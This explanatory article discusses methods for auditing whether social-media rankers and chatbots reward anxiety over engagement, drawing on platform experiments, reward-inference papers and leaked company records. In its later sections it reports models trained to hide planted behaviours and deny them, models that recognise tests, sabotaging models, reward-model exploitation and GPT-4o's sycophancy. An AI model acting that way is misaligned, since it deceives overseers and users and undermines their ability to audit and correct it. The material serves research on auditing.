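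The experiment also bears on engagement as a rival explanation. If hostile posts brought no extra engagement, a ranker that rewarded only engagement would not promote them, and a feed full of them would need some other explanation. The preprint reports no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes, reposts or replies, but its estimates are rough. Participants with fewer hostile posts spent 42 minutes a day on X against 47 in their control group, and participants with more hostile posts spent 41 against 44. Because time was lower in both treated groups, it is hard to attribute the difference to hostility. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that filtering out hostile posts slightly reduced time spent and likes. The effect on engagement was therefore probably small, but the evidence does not show that it was zero.

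The three days before the treatment are more informative about individual posts. Participants liked 4.6% of the hostile posts they saw, 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of nonpolitical posts. An auditor who compared hostile posts with everything else in the feed could therefore find that they were liked more often, while one who compared them only with other political posts would find that they were liked less often.

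### Seven weeks with one feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, describe the seven-week trial mentioned earlier, which changed the whole ranking instead of one kind of post. The main results cover 4,965 X users in the United States. The researchers paid them in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed.

Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also raised a measure of life dissatisfaction by 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The wellbeing result is weak evidence about anxiety, because people can worry about the news for seven weeks and still be satisfied with their lives.

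The researchers sorted posts by political leaning and type of account but did not measure their emotional tone. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from entertainment accounts were about 21% more common and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Less news and more entertainment might make a feed calmer, and more activism might make it more alarming, but the figures do not show which effect was larger.

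The trial's most useful lesson for an auditor is that turning a ranker on and turning it off are different experiments. Turning it on shifted people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off had no measurable effect. Part of the explanation may be the lasting change in whom people followed. At the end of the trial, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. For the same reason, a trial that only turned a ranker off could miss anxiety that the ranker had caused. (People who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.)

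In both experiments on X, the researchers did not know the ranker's full objective. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own rankings. Rankings that the researchers built to reward engagement increased moral outrage and political content. Rewarding engagement was therefore enough to produce the outrage, so an outsider who finds similar outrage on another platform can't treat it as evidence that the platform rewards outrage directly. The same caution applies to anxiety, although the experiment did not establish that engagement rankings increase it.

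### Making anxiety and engagement pull apart

An auditor can change the inputs to learn how a system responds to behaviour, or change the feed to learn how it affects people. Neither experiment can separate a weight on anxiety from a weight on engagement when the alarming posts also have the higher expected engagement. The auditor needs pairs like posts P and Q, in which the calm post has the higher expected engagement. Finding such pairs is much of the work on a live platform, because the system's forecasts are hidden.

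Experiments should use existing posts, since an invented flood warning could frighten or misdirect people. The two posts in a pair should cover the same subject and be similar in age, length, format and author's follower count. Raters can score how alarming each post is.

The auditor then has to estimate engagement independently of the platform's ranking. Public like counts are unsuitable because the ranking determines who sees a post. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used could place the posts at random positions in volunteers' feeds and record the reactions. Suppose the experiment gives these results.

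| Reaction | Calm post | Alarming post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, per 100 views | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Replies, per 100 views | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reposts, per 100 views | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average seconds on screen | 9 | 7 |

The auditor doesn't need to know how the platform weights these reactions, because the calm post leads on every one of them. Any formula that adds them up with weights of zero or more will score the calm post at least as high as the alarming one. This holds even if replies count far more than likes, as they once did on X. A reaction missing from the table could still reverse the order. The comparison should also include reactions that lower a post's score, such as hiding it, and the calm post should attract no more of these than the alarming one.

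Small differences in rare reactions take a lot of data to confirm. To reliably distinguish 1.2 replies per 100 views from 1.0, the auditor would need about 43,000 views of each post. In practice, the auditor would have to group many similar posts and compare the groups.

Averages across volunteers are still not enough, because a feed forecasts how each particular user will react. Sock puppets can help with this if the auditor runs them in mirrored sets. Accounts in one set react to calm posts and scroll past alarming ones. Accounts in the other set do the opposite, at the same rates. Let *d* be the lead in forecast engagement that an account's history gives to the kind of post it prefers, and let *c* be the lead that other people's behaviour gives to the alarming post, which is negative if most people prefer the calm one. If the alarming post scores *D* points higher on anxiety, its total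 lead is

*c* + *d* + λ*D* for the alarm-seeking accounts, and

*c* − *d* + λ*D* for the calm-seeking accounts.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only 2*d*, the effect of personalisation, which is roughly what the YouTube audit measured. Averaging the two lines removes *d* and leaves *c* + λ*D*. With *c* at −0.2, *d* at 2, *D* at 4 and λ at 0.1, the leads are 2.2 and −1.8, and their average is 0.2. The average is positive although most people prefer the calm post, so λ must be above zero. An outsider sees rankings instead of scores, but if the rankings are somewhat random, a positive average would mean that alarm-seeking accounts get their preferred post on top more often than calm-seeking accounts get theirs.

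This inference assumes that the system's forecasts roughly match the reactions the auditor measured. If the system wrongly expects most people to prefer the alarming post, *c* is positive and an imbalance appears even with λ at zero. The auditor can partly check for this by giving accounts longer histories. As an account accumulates evidence of its tastes, a good forecaster should rely less on what other people do, so an imbalance caused by *c* should shrink, while one caused by λ should persist. Thirty videos were enough to change YouTube's sidebar in the bot experiment, but the sidebar depends so much on the current video that this may reveal little about how fast the system learns. And if the imbalance levels off above zero, *c* could still be the cause, because the system may always give some weight to other users' behavior.

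The auditor should run the same contests with joyful posts in place of the alarming ones. If the joyful posts also rank higher than their measured engagement can explain, the system may favour strong emotion of any kind, or something else that vivid posts share. There would be strong evidence for the objective claim if the result appeared only for alarming posts, in pairs where the calm post did better on every measured reaction, and persisted as histories grew. Even then, the cause could be a lasting error in the forecasts for alarming posts, or a reward for some reaction that nobody outside the company can see.

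Such a test would need a large sample. If the true rate at which the alarming post wins is 55%, the auditor needs about 780 independent contests to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rate is 51%, the auditor needs nearly 20,000. Contests in the same account's feed are not independent, because they share a history, so the auditor needs many accounts as well as many posts.

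Platforms make these experiments difficult to run. Haroon and colleagues left their puppets signed out because YouTube's phone verification made 100,000 signed-in accounts impractical. Habib and Nithyanand used an undocumented YouTube interface because bot detection on the ordinary website makes large audits slow and expensive. They checked that the interface gave similar recommendations. Accounts with the same preference had an average similarity of 0.41 when one used the interface and the other the website, compared with 0.43 when both used the same route and 0.11 for accounts with different preferences.

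A platform can also modify its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing, as Gauthier and colleagues note. Running both sets of accounts in the same hours ensures that any change affects both, but if the algorithm does change, the result is an average over two different rankers.

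## Tests on models whose objective is known

If an auditor runs the mirrored accounts on a real feed and estimates that λ is about 0.3, but the company says it is zero, nobody outside the company can tell who is right, because the formula is secret. Researchers therefore have to test methods for inferring objectives on systems whose objective they already know, usually because they trained them. A method that fails these tests deserves little trust elsewhere, and even one that passes may still fail on a commercial system that differs from the test systems.

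Most of these trials use language models, which researchers can retrain and sample as often as they like. Researchers did not plant a bias toward anxiety in any of the trials described here, but in several they planted other preferences that raters or software can score in a text, just as they can score anxiety.

### Inferring a reward from paired texts

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), an early test of this kind, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing texts from before and after training. The reward they inferred from the larger model correctly labelled 89% of texts as toxic or non-toxic, slightly more than the classifier itself did.

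The inferred reward was more accurate than the classifier on labelled texts, but an auditor wants to recover the reward used in training. That reward was the classifier itself, so a perfect copy would have repeated its mistakes. Accuracy on labelled texts shows that the inferred reward is a good toxicity detector, but not that it is the reward used in training.

The choice of texts also made the task easier. Each pair contrasted a non-toxic text from the trained model with a toxic one from the original model, so the researchers had already sorted the texts by the quality they hoped to find. An auditor who compared a chatbot's most alarming answers with its predecessor's calmest ones would infer a reward for alarm regardless of the chatbot's real objective.

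*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, uses a more careful method. It reports a distribution over candidate reward functions instead of a single estimate, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Their main test again used a toxicity classifier as the true reward. A baseline model and a version trained with that reward each continued the same prompts for about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers averaged the language model's internal representations of the words in each text to get a list of numbers, called features. The method as tested therefore used more than outputs, although an outsider could take the features from any public model instead.

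The inferred reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Let θ be the list of weights, and let Δφ be the features of the trained model's text minus those of the baseline's text for the same prompt. The probability that the trained model's text is the preferred one is

σ(αθᵀΔφ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θᵀΔφ is the difference in reward between the two texts, the constant α sets how sharply preferences respond to that difference, and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose α is 1 and there are only two features, engagement with a weight of 1 and anxiety with a weight of 0.5. If the trained model's text is 1 point more engaging and 2 points more alarming, the difference in reward is 2 and the probability is 88%. If both weights were zero, the probability would be 50%.

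Before looking at any pairs, Bou and colleagues assume a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. They then use the pairs to shift belief toward weights that make the observed preferences likely. They do this in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced. The distribution should narrow as evidence accumulates. If it widens, the pairs may conflict, or the reward may not have the assumed form.

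The method was tested on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the tests were repeated with helpfulness as the true reward. The table gives the results for two of Meta's Llama models. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the trained model's text gets the higher reward | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
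| Chance that a good text gets a higher reward than a bad one | 83% | 92% | 70% | 70% |

The method recovered a useful signal for both toxicity and helpfulness, but a larger model helped much more with toxicity. One likely reason is that the inferred reward depends only on the answer, not the question. This matters less for toxicity, since a slur is toxic in reply to almost any question, than for helpfulness, since an answer that helps with one question is useless for another. Anxiety probably falls between the two, because a warning about chest pain is alarmist in reply to one message and proportionate in reply to another.

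To check for shortcuts, the researchers put irrelevant keywords into some prompts and found that the inferred reward was less certain for the resulting texts. Sorting by this uncertainty separated these texts from the rest with a score of 0.86–0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while sorting by the toxicity classifier's output scored only 0.55–0.58. The uncertainty also rose with a text's distance from the texts used to fit the reward, with a correlation of 0.989.

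That correlation follows largely from the arithmetic. In a linear reward, doubt about a feature's weight adds more to the uncertainty of the score when the text has an extreme value of that feature, so unusual texts get more uncertain scores. An auditor can use the check to flag unusual texts, but not an ordinary text in which anxiety and engagement rise together as usual.

The last step was to retrain the baseline model with the inferred reward. Rewards from the second round onward reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words only because they have almost no content. Yet a single-round version of the method ranked pairs about as accurately as the five-round version (76.0% against 75.2%). Two inferred rewards can therefore predict a model's choices about equally well but have very different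 effects when used to train another model.

### A precise estimate of the wrong weight

Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. They measure this narrowing with the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It was −196 for the single-round version and −897 for the five-round version, but that drop is spread over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers the smaller Llama model uses to represent a token, the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by only about 16%.

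A distribution can also narrow around an answer that the data do not support. Suppose that, as with the four posts, the more alarming text in every pair is also more engaging by the same amount, *d*. If the model puts a weight of *w* on engagement and *v* on anxiety, the probability that it chooses the more alarming text is σ(α(*w* + *v*)*d*), which again depends only on the sum of the weights.

Suppose the true weights are *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, so the objective claim is false. Suppose also that each weight starts with a bell curve of standard deviation 1, and the pairs show that the sum is 1, give or take 0.1. An exact calculation would split the sum evenly, estimating each weight at about 0.5, because both start with the same curve. It would also give each weight a standard deviation of 0.71, so the auditor would see that *v* could easily be zero.

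Bou and colleagues use an approximation instead, because the exact distribution has no simple formula. It treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, but in this example the uncertainties are tightly linked, since any increase in *v* requires an almost equal decrease in *w*. As a result, the approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The auditor would report a weight on anxiety of 0.5, five standard deviations above zero, for a model that gives anxiety no weight. Four times as many pairs would cut the reported standard deviation to 0.05, while the exact standard deviation would stay at 0.71.

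Features of real texts are seldom perfectly correlated, and the error shrinks as the correlation weakens. But an auditor should check how strongly anxiety and engagement are correlated in the pairs before relying on a narrow distribution.

A missing feature causes a similar mistake even when the calculation is exact. A chatbot trained to keep people talking might respond to signs in the conversation that a particular user will reply. The features describe only the chatbot's answer, so they may not capture this kind of engagement. If each extra point of anxiety usually comes with 0.8 points of unmeasured engagement, and engagement has a weight of 1, anxiety's estimated weight will be about 0.8 too high. Using a hundred times as many pairs would make the estimate ten times as precise but would not reduce this error.

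If the true reward was engagement alone but the auditor assumes equal weights on engagement and anxiety, retraining the baseline model with those weights might expose the error. The retrained model's outputs will diverge from those of the audited model if it learns to write texts that are alarming but dull, but the two models may remain indistinguishable if every alarming text it can write is also engaging.

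*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes describing the full set of rewards that fit the behaviour and using it to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. In the example, the set would include every division of the combined weight between engagement and anxiety. The auditor could then correctly report that *v* lies between 0 and about 1, though this is less precise than reporting 0.5.

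More recent methods recover rewards more accurately but don't remove the ambiguity. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also compares samples from before and after training, and its reconstructed rewards correlate with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. The paper aims only to find a reward that explains the behaviour faithfully, not the exact one used in training.

A correlation of 0.89 is not very high for the objective claim. Suppose the true reward is *e* + 0.5*a*, where *e* is engagement and *a* is anxiety, and the two are independent and have equal variance. A reconstruction containing only *e* would have a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward, even though it omits anxiety entirely.

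*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write candidate rewards as computer programs, which an auditor could search for a line about anxiety. In four simulated robot-movement tasks, agents trained on the inferred programs scored 77% to 98% as high as agents trained on the true reward. A readable program is easier to challenge than a list of 2,048 weights, but readability would not help an auditor choose between a program that returns the engagement score and one that returns the anxiety score, because both are equally readable and both would rank the four posts correctly.

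### What a comparison with a baseline model leaves out

The methods for language models need a baseline, meaning the same model before the training that the auditor wants to explain. Beigi and colleagues state the assumed relationship. The trained model's probability of writing a text is proportional to

baseline probability × e^(*R*/β),

where *R* is the text's reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the baseline.

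Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a new virus either calmly or alarmingly. If the baseline model gives the alarming answer 40% of the time and the trained model gives it 60% of the time, the inferred reward for the alarming answer is about 0.81 × β higher than for the calm one. If the baseline already gave the alarming answer 60% of the time, the two inferred rewards are equal. An auditor would then infer that the later training did not reward alarm. That may be true, but most users would still get the alarming answer, because the inferred reward describes only what changed between the two models, not everything the trained model favours.

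Outsiders often cannot get a suitable baseline for a commercial chatbot. The company's previous release is a poor substitute because it may also differ from the current one in size, training text and much else, and the inferred reward would include the effects of those differences too. For a feed, the closest equivalent would be a copy of the ranker from before the company changed its objective, and probably only the company has that copy.

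### Searching for planted behaviours

In a different kind of trial, an auditor receives a model with a planted behaviour and has to describe that behaviour in words. AuditBench, the source of some of the sampling techniques described earlier, contains 56 such models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

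The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under audit in every set-up, and in most it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on each audited model.

| What the agent could use | Runs with a correct guess |
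|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling the answer, in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three techniques, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |

In the batch versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent received all the results together. Without batches, adding the same techniques to ordinary chat did not improve results, partly because the agent often didn't use them. It never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger agent would probably do better, so the figures are not an upper limit on what current auditors can achieve.

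An outsider with a public chat window cannot use the three best tools, so 35.5% is the more relevant figure for them. Two of the tools, continuing raw text and writing the user's next message, require control of the hidden markers that divide a conversation into turns. Some current models no longer allow the third, prefilling, at all. The outsider could still send large batches of ordinary prompts, but none of the set-ups tested exactly that. The closest was Petri, an automated tool that holds hundreds of conversations based on a standard list of scenarios. Agents that could read Petri's results succeeded in 30.9% of runs, although its scenarios mostly concerned sabotage and similar dangers and did not suit some of the planted behaviours well.

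Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviours. Some were trained on example conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on documents that described the model as having it. The best tool succeeded in 83–87% of runs on the document-trained models. When these models continue raw text, they may produce text close to their training documents.

The same tool helped much less with the models trained on conversations. For those that also received the stronger of two kinds of training against admissions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average across set-ups was 22.2%. A chatbot that became alarmist because the people rating its answers liked vivid warnings would also have learned this from conversations. The lower figures may therefore be the better guide to such a case, although a company would have little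 reason to train the chatbot to deny being alarmist.

Detection also depends on how visible the behaviour is. Ordinary chat was enough to identify flattery reliably, because flattery shows up in most answers. The agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs when concern for animal welfare led models to withhold information from users who might harm animals, but in only 17 of 64 when models deferred to users who were wrong. It would probably be easy to identify a chatbot that added a frightening sentence to every answer about health, but harder if it did so only for certain diseases.

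None of the five white-box tools matched the best black-box tools overall. One, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

White-box methods have improved since then. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With it, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the best black-box tool tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83–91% on the document-trained models with a better version of honesty steering. The poor early results therefore came from the particular tools as well as from the difficulty of reading a model's internals.

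### Ten guesses and no innocent models

AuditBench counts a run as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Ten independent guesses, each with an 8.3% chance of being right, would include a correct one in about 58% of runs. Real guesses are neither independent nor equally good, and the agent's first choice was probably right more than 8.3% of the time. But a regulator given ten possible faults, most of them imaginary, still has to find out which one is real.

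The benchmark is harder than a typical audit in one respect, because the agent did not know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was much harder than testing it. In one case, summaries of a model's conversations plainly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook this for a tendency to please the user. An auditor who already suspects a bias toward anxiety can test for it directly.

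The main danger for that auditor is a false positive. AuditBench cannot measure how often one would occur, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. Without that rate, the auditor cannot tell how likely a positive result is to be correct. Suppose that 10 chatbots out of 100 favour alarm, and an audit detects 58% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will produce about 6 correct positives and 9 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about one positive in seven would be false.

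In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two benign ones. This is encouraging, but an audit that wrongly flagged 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time. The three sabotaging models had also not been trained to hide what they were doing.

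Even the researchers who plant a behaviour do not know everything about the resulting model. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that errors in the training data had taught some of their first models to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. They found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An agent that reported this fault would have been right but scored nothing, because the fault was not the planted behaviour.

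### A behaviour is not an objective

AuditBench counts a guess as correct if it describes what the model does. Suppose an agent correctly reports that a chatbot adds warnings to medical answers, opens news summaries with the death toll and tells travellers about crime. The report might be good evidence for the disparity claim and, with a suitable comparison, for the causal claim. But it wouldn't show whether training rewarded alarm, thoroughness or longer conversations, any of which could produce all three habits.

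Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to a model that researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model had dozens of odd habits, all serving the single goal of getting high scores. Across 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 such habits with the add-on and 2 without it. The answers never stated that the model was trying to score well with the reward model.

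An auditor can still use a list like this to derive predictions. If the chatbot's warnings serve to prolong conversations, they should become rarer when a warning would make the user leave, whereas if training rewarded alarm itself, they should persist even then. To test this, the auditor would need to know what the chatbot predicts the user will do, as with posts P and Q.

### Behaviour that an audit does not bring out

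Black-box audits can miss behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances, and models may act differently when they recognise a test. Some of this narrow behaviour arises without anyone planting it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses Gemma 3, a Google model that writes apparently distressed replies, but only after several turns of conversation. An auditor who sent it a thousand single questions could easily conclude that its tone was calm. Kane and colleagues distinguished it from two other models by retraining a limited share of each model's parameters and measuring how readily each one took up the distressed style, a test that requires more than reading outputs.

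Developers treat models' ability to recognize tests as a practical problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the auditing tool's scenarios more realistic, so that models would be less likely to notice the audit. In March 2026, Anthropic described a way to measure how easily an observer can distinguish Petri's conversations from real use, and tested whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments made the conversations more realistic.

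For this problem, passive observation has an advantage over query access because it records what the system did when nobody was testing it. An auditor could ask volunteers for their past conversations with a chatbot and put the health questions from them to the same chatbot in a formal test. If 15% of the answers the volunteers received were alarming but only 5% of the test answers were, the test would be a poor guide to what the public receives. The gap would not prove that the chatbot had recognised the test, since the volunteers' earlier messages might have prompted the alarming answers. Replaying whole conversations would help separate these explanations.

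## What code, company records and legal powers have revealed

In the trials with planted behaviours, researchers could check an auditor's answer because they had trained the models themselves. Outsiders who allege bias in a commercial system rarely find out whether they are right. Occasionally, though, a leak, a code release or a company statement has revealed part of the truth after people had drawn conclusions from the outputs.

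### Facebook and the angry face

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed to increase "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to complain that the change rewarded divisive posts. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the email from internal documents. Peretti pointed to a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that "extremely disturbing news" was also doing well. The email was better evidence than one user's log because BuzzFeed could compare the results of many of its posts, but BuzzFeed also had a commercial interest in complaining.

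The following March, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reached a similar view using engagement figures from the tracking company NewsWhip. "Angry" was the top emoji reaction to political content, and the most shared story of the year so far was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Nieman Lab described Facebook as a place where people go to get angry and scared, but noted that the same content might have risen without the algorithm's help. The caution was justified because engagement figures record how people reacted to posts but not how the algorithm ranked them.

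In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed documents that showed how the company scored posts. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the values for early 2018. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook could then reduce the points for weaker relationships, for instance multiplying them by 0.3 if the two people were strangers. An angry face therefore earned five times as many points as a like, but the same number as a heart or a laugh. Facebook later cut the angry face to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told staff that the value would fall to zero.

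The original values do not single out anger. According to Metz, the company based them partly on surveys asking more than 69,000 people which interactions they found meaningful, and partly on experiments that predicted how much more people would post after receiving extra likes or comments. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for users' wellbeing, but the documents also show that people inside the company were alarmed by falling engagement. On this evidence, an outsider would have been wrong to say that Facebook set out to reward anger for its own sake.

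Peretti's causal complaint is better supported. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices, but their evidence was uneven. A November 2018 memo found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended to other publishers, but this is only a correlation. One Polish political party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%, but parties have a reason to blame the algorithm for their own tone. The most direct test that Hagey and Horwitz mention concerned false content, which became less common when Facebook weakened a boost for civic and health posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Neither account describes a comparable test for anger or anxiety.

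The records also show whether the company intended the alarm in its feed, failed to notice it or knowingly tolerated it, which a feed alone cannot show. By April 2020 Zuckerberg had heard a proposal to weaken that boost more widely. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the interaction score. The company had not aimed at the side effect, but it knew about it and would accept it to protect engagement.

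Setting the angry face's weight to zero did not necessarily remove the reward for making people angry. Ignoring the adjustments for relationships, a post with 40 angry faces and 10 substantial comments would earn 500 points (200 + 300) under the 2018 values, 360 with the angry face at 1.5, and 300 with it at zero. The formula awards those last 300 points for the comments, even if they are a quarrel. An auditor who found the feed just as angry in 2021 therefore could not have inferred that angry faces still carried weight.

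Labels in company records can mislead as well. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists a document about a variable called "p(anger)", presumably the predicted probability of an angry reaction. According to the document's title, the company used the variable to reduce the influence of angry reactions, but someone who saw only its name in the code might take it as proof that Facebook rewarded anger. Even a weight of zero needs interpreting, because according to a July 2020 document quoted by Metz, staff consulted the communications team about whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

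The documents reveal much less about anxiety, because Facebook had no emoji for fear. A frightened reader might comment, share a warning or choose the sad face, and the points for those actions would not distinguish that reader from a grieving or sociable one.

### What X published and what it left out

Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* recounts a 2021 study in which Twitter found that its ranking amplified right-leaning news organisations more than left-leaning ones. Many conservative users had believed that the platform restricted their reach. The finding was an average, so Twitter could still have demoted particular conservative accounts. But users who noticed their own posts doing badly had no way of seeing that average.

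Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and found a standard system for predicting engagement. Trained models estimate the probability of each reaction, and a formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Citing users' privacy, Twitter withheld the trained models and their training data. It also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules. The company stores the weights separately from the code so that it can change them often, but it published them too, and Narayanan considered them the most important part of the release.

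In the version that Twitter posted in April 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply had a weight of 13.5, and negative feedback (such as clicking "not interested") had a weight of −74. The table applies these three weights to invented posts.

| | Calm post | Alarming post | Alarming post that annoys more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
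| Chance of negative feedback | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Score | 0.03 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The formula has no term for anxiety, yet it ranks the second post far above the first. A rise of 0.3 percentage points in negative feedback is enough to put the alarming post last. Whether this formula promoted alarm therefore depended on the models' predictions for real users, which outsiders did not have. The release was good evidence that the main formula had no hand-written weight on anxiety in April 2023, but it could not rule out that the models' predictions systematically overestimated reactions to alarming posts.

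Outsiders also misread the code they were given. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, early reports that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine were wrong because they confused the main feed with the company's audio chat feature. Other lines of the code labelled posts by whether the author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used these labels only for statistics, and deleted them. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, treats them as evidence of favouritism. The labels show that the system could tell these groups apart, but finding out whether it treated them differently would require the code that uses the labels or a test of the running system. Such tests were becoming harder to run at the same time, because Twitter had raised the price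 of large-scale data access to about $500,000 a year.

In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranking system, and Musk promised monthly updates. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the company had removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, leaving a large neural network to predict reactions from each user's history. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that the release apparently omitted the weights on the predicted reactions, the training data and the final model. It therefore revealed less about what the system was optimizing for than the 2023 release had.

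Wiedemann argues that X no longer needs to write a political preference into its code, because the network has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is plausible for any system trained on engagement, but it is an inference from the type of training, since nobody outside X could inspect the network. Even if the argument is correct, it would not show that the network's objective is to cause public anxiety, because the network would still be optimizing for engagement.

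The list of predicted reactions has changed too. Narayanan approved that the 2023 formula did not seem to count how long a user pauses on a post, because rewarding pauses promotes things that people cannot help staring at. According to *X's Feed Ranking Algorithm*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, the new system predicts 14 kinds of reaction, including pausing. If so, an auditor who relied on the 2023 list and saw a grim post outrank a better-liked one could attribute the ranking to a bias toward anxiety, when the system had ranked the post higher because it predicted that users would pause on it.

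xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes an update of 15 May 2026 that added a script to run the whole process from finding posts to ranking them. According to the DEV post, the code comes with a small pre-trained model. With such a model, an outsider could submit pairs like posts P and Q and read off the predicted reactions instead of guessing them. The results would apply to the live feed only if the small model made the same errors as the one X runs. The outsider would also need the current weights to turn the predictions into a ranking.

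### A flattering ChatGPT and a fixated Grok

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. This might well have made worried users more anxious.

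Many people would guess from such outputs that OpenAI had trained the model to please, and the company's account partly supports that guess. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The combined reward could favour flattery without any part of it referring to flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a plain answer 7 and a flattering one 6, while predicted user ratings give them 6 and 8. Training favours the plain answer when the main signal has all the weight, but switches to the flattering one once user ratings have more than a third of it.

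OpenAI's explanation was tentative. It had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, and it suspected that the memory feature sometimes made the problem worse. Even a company with the training records may therefore need further experiments to tell which change caused a pattern. OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had also missed the problem, and both had good results. Some expert testers reading the outputs felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model.

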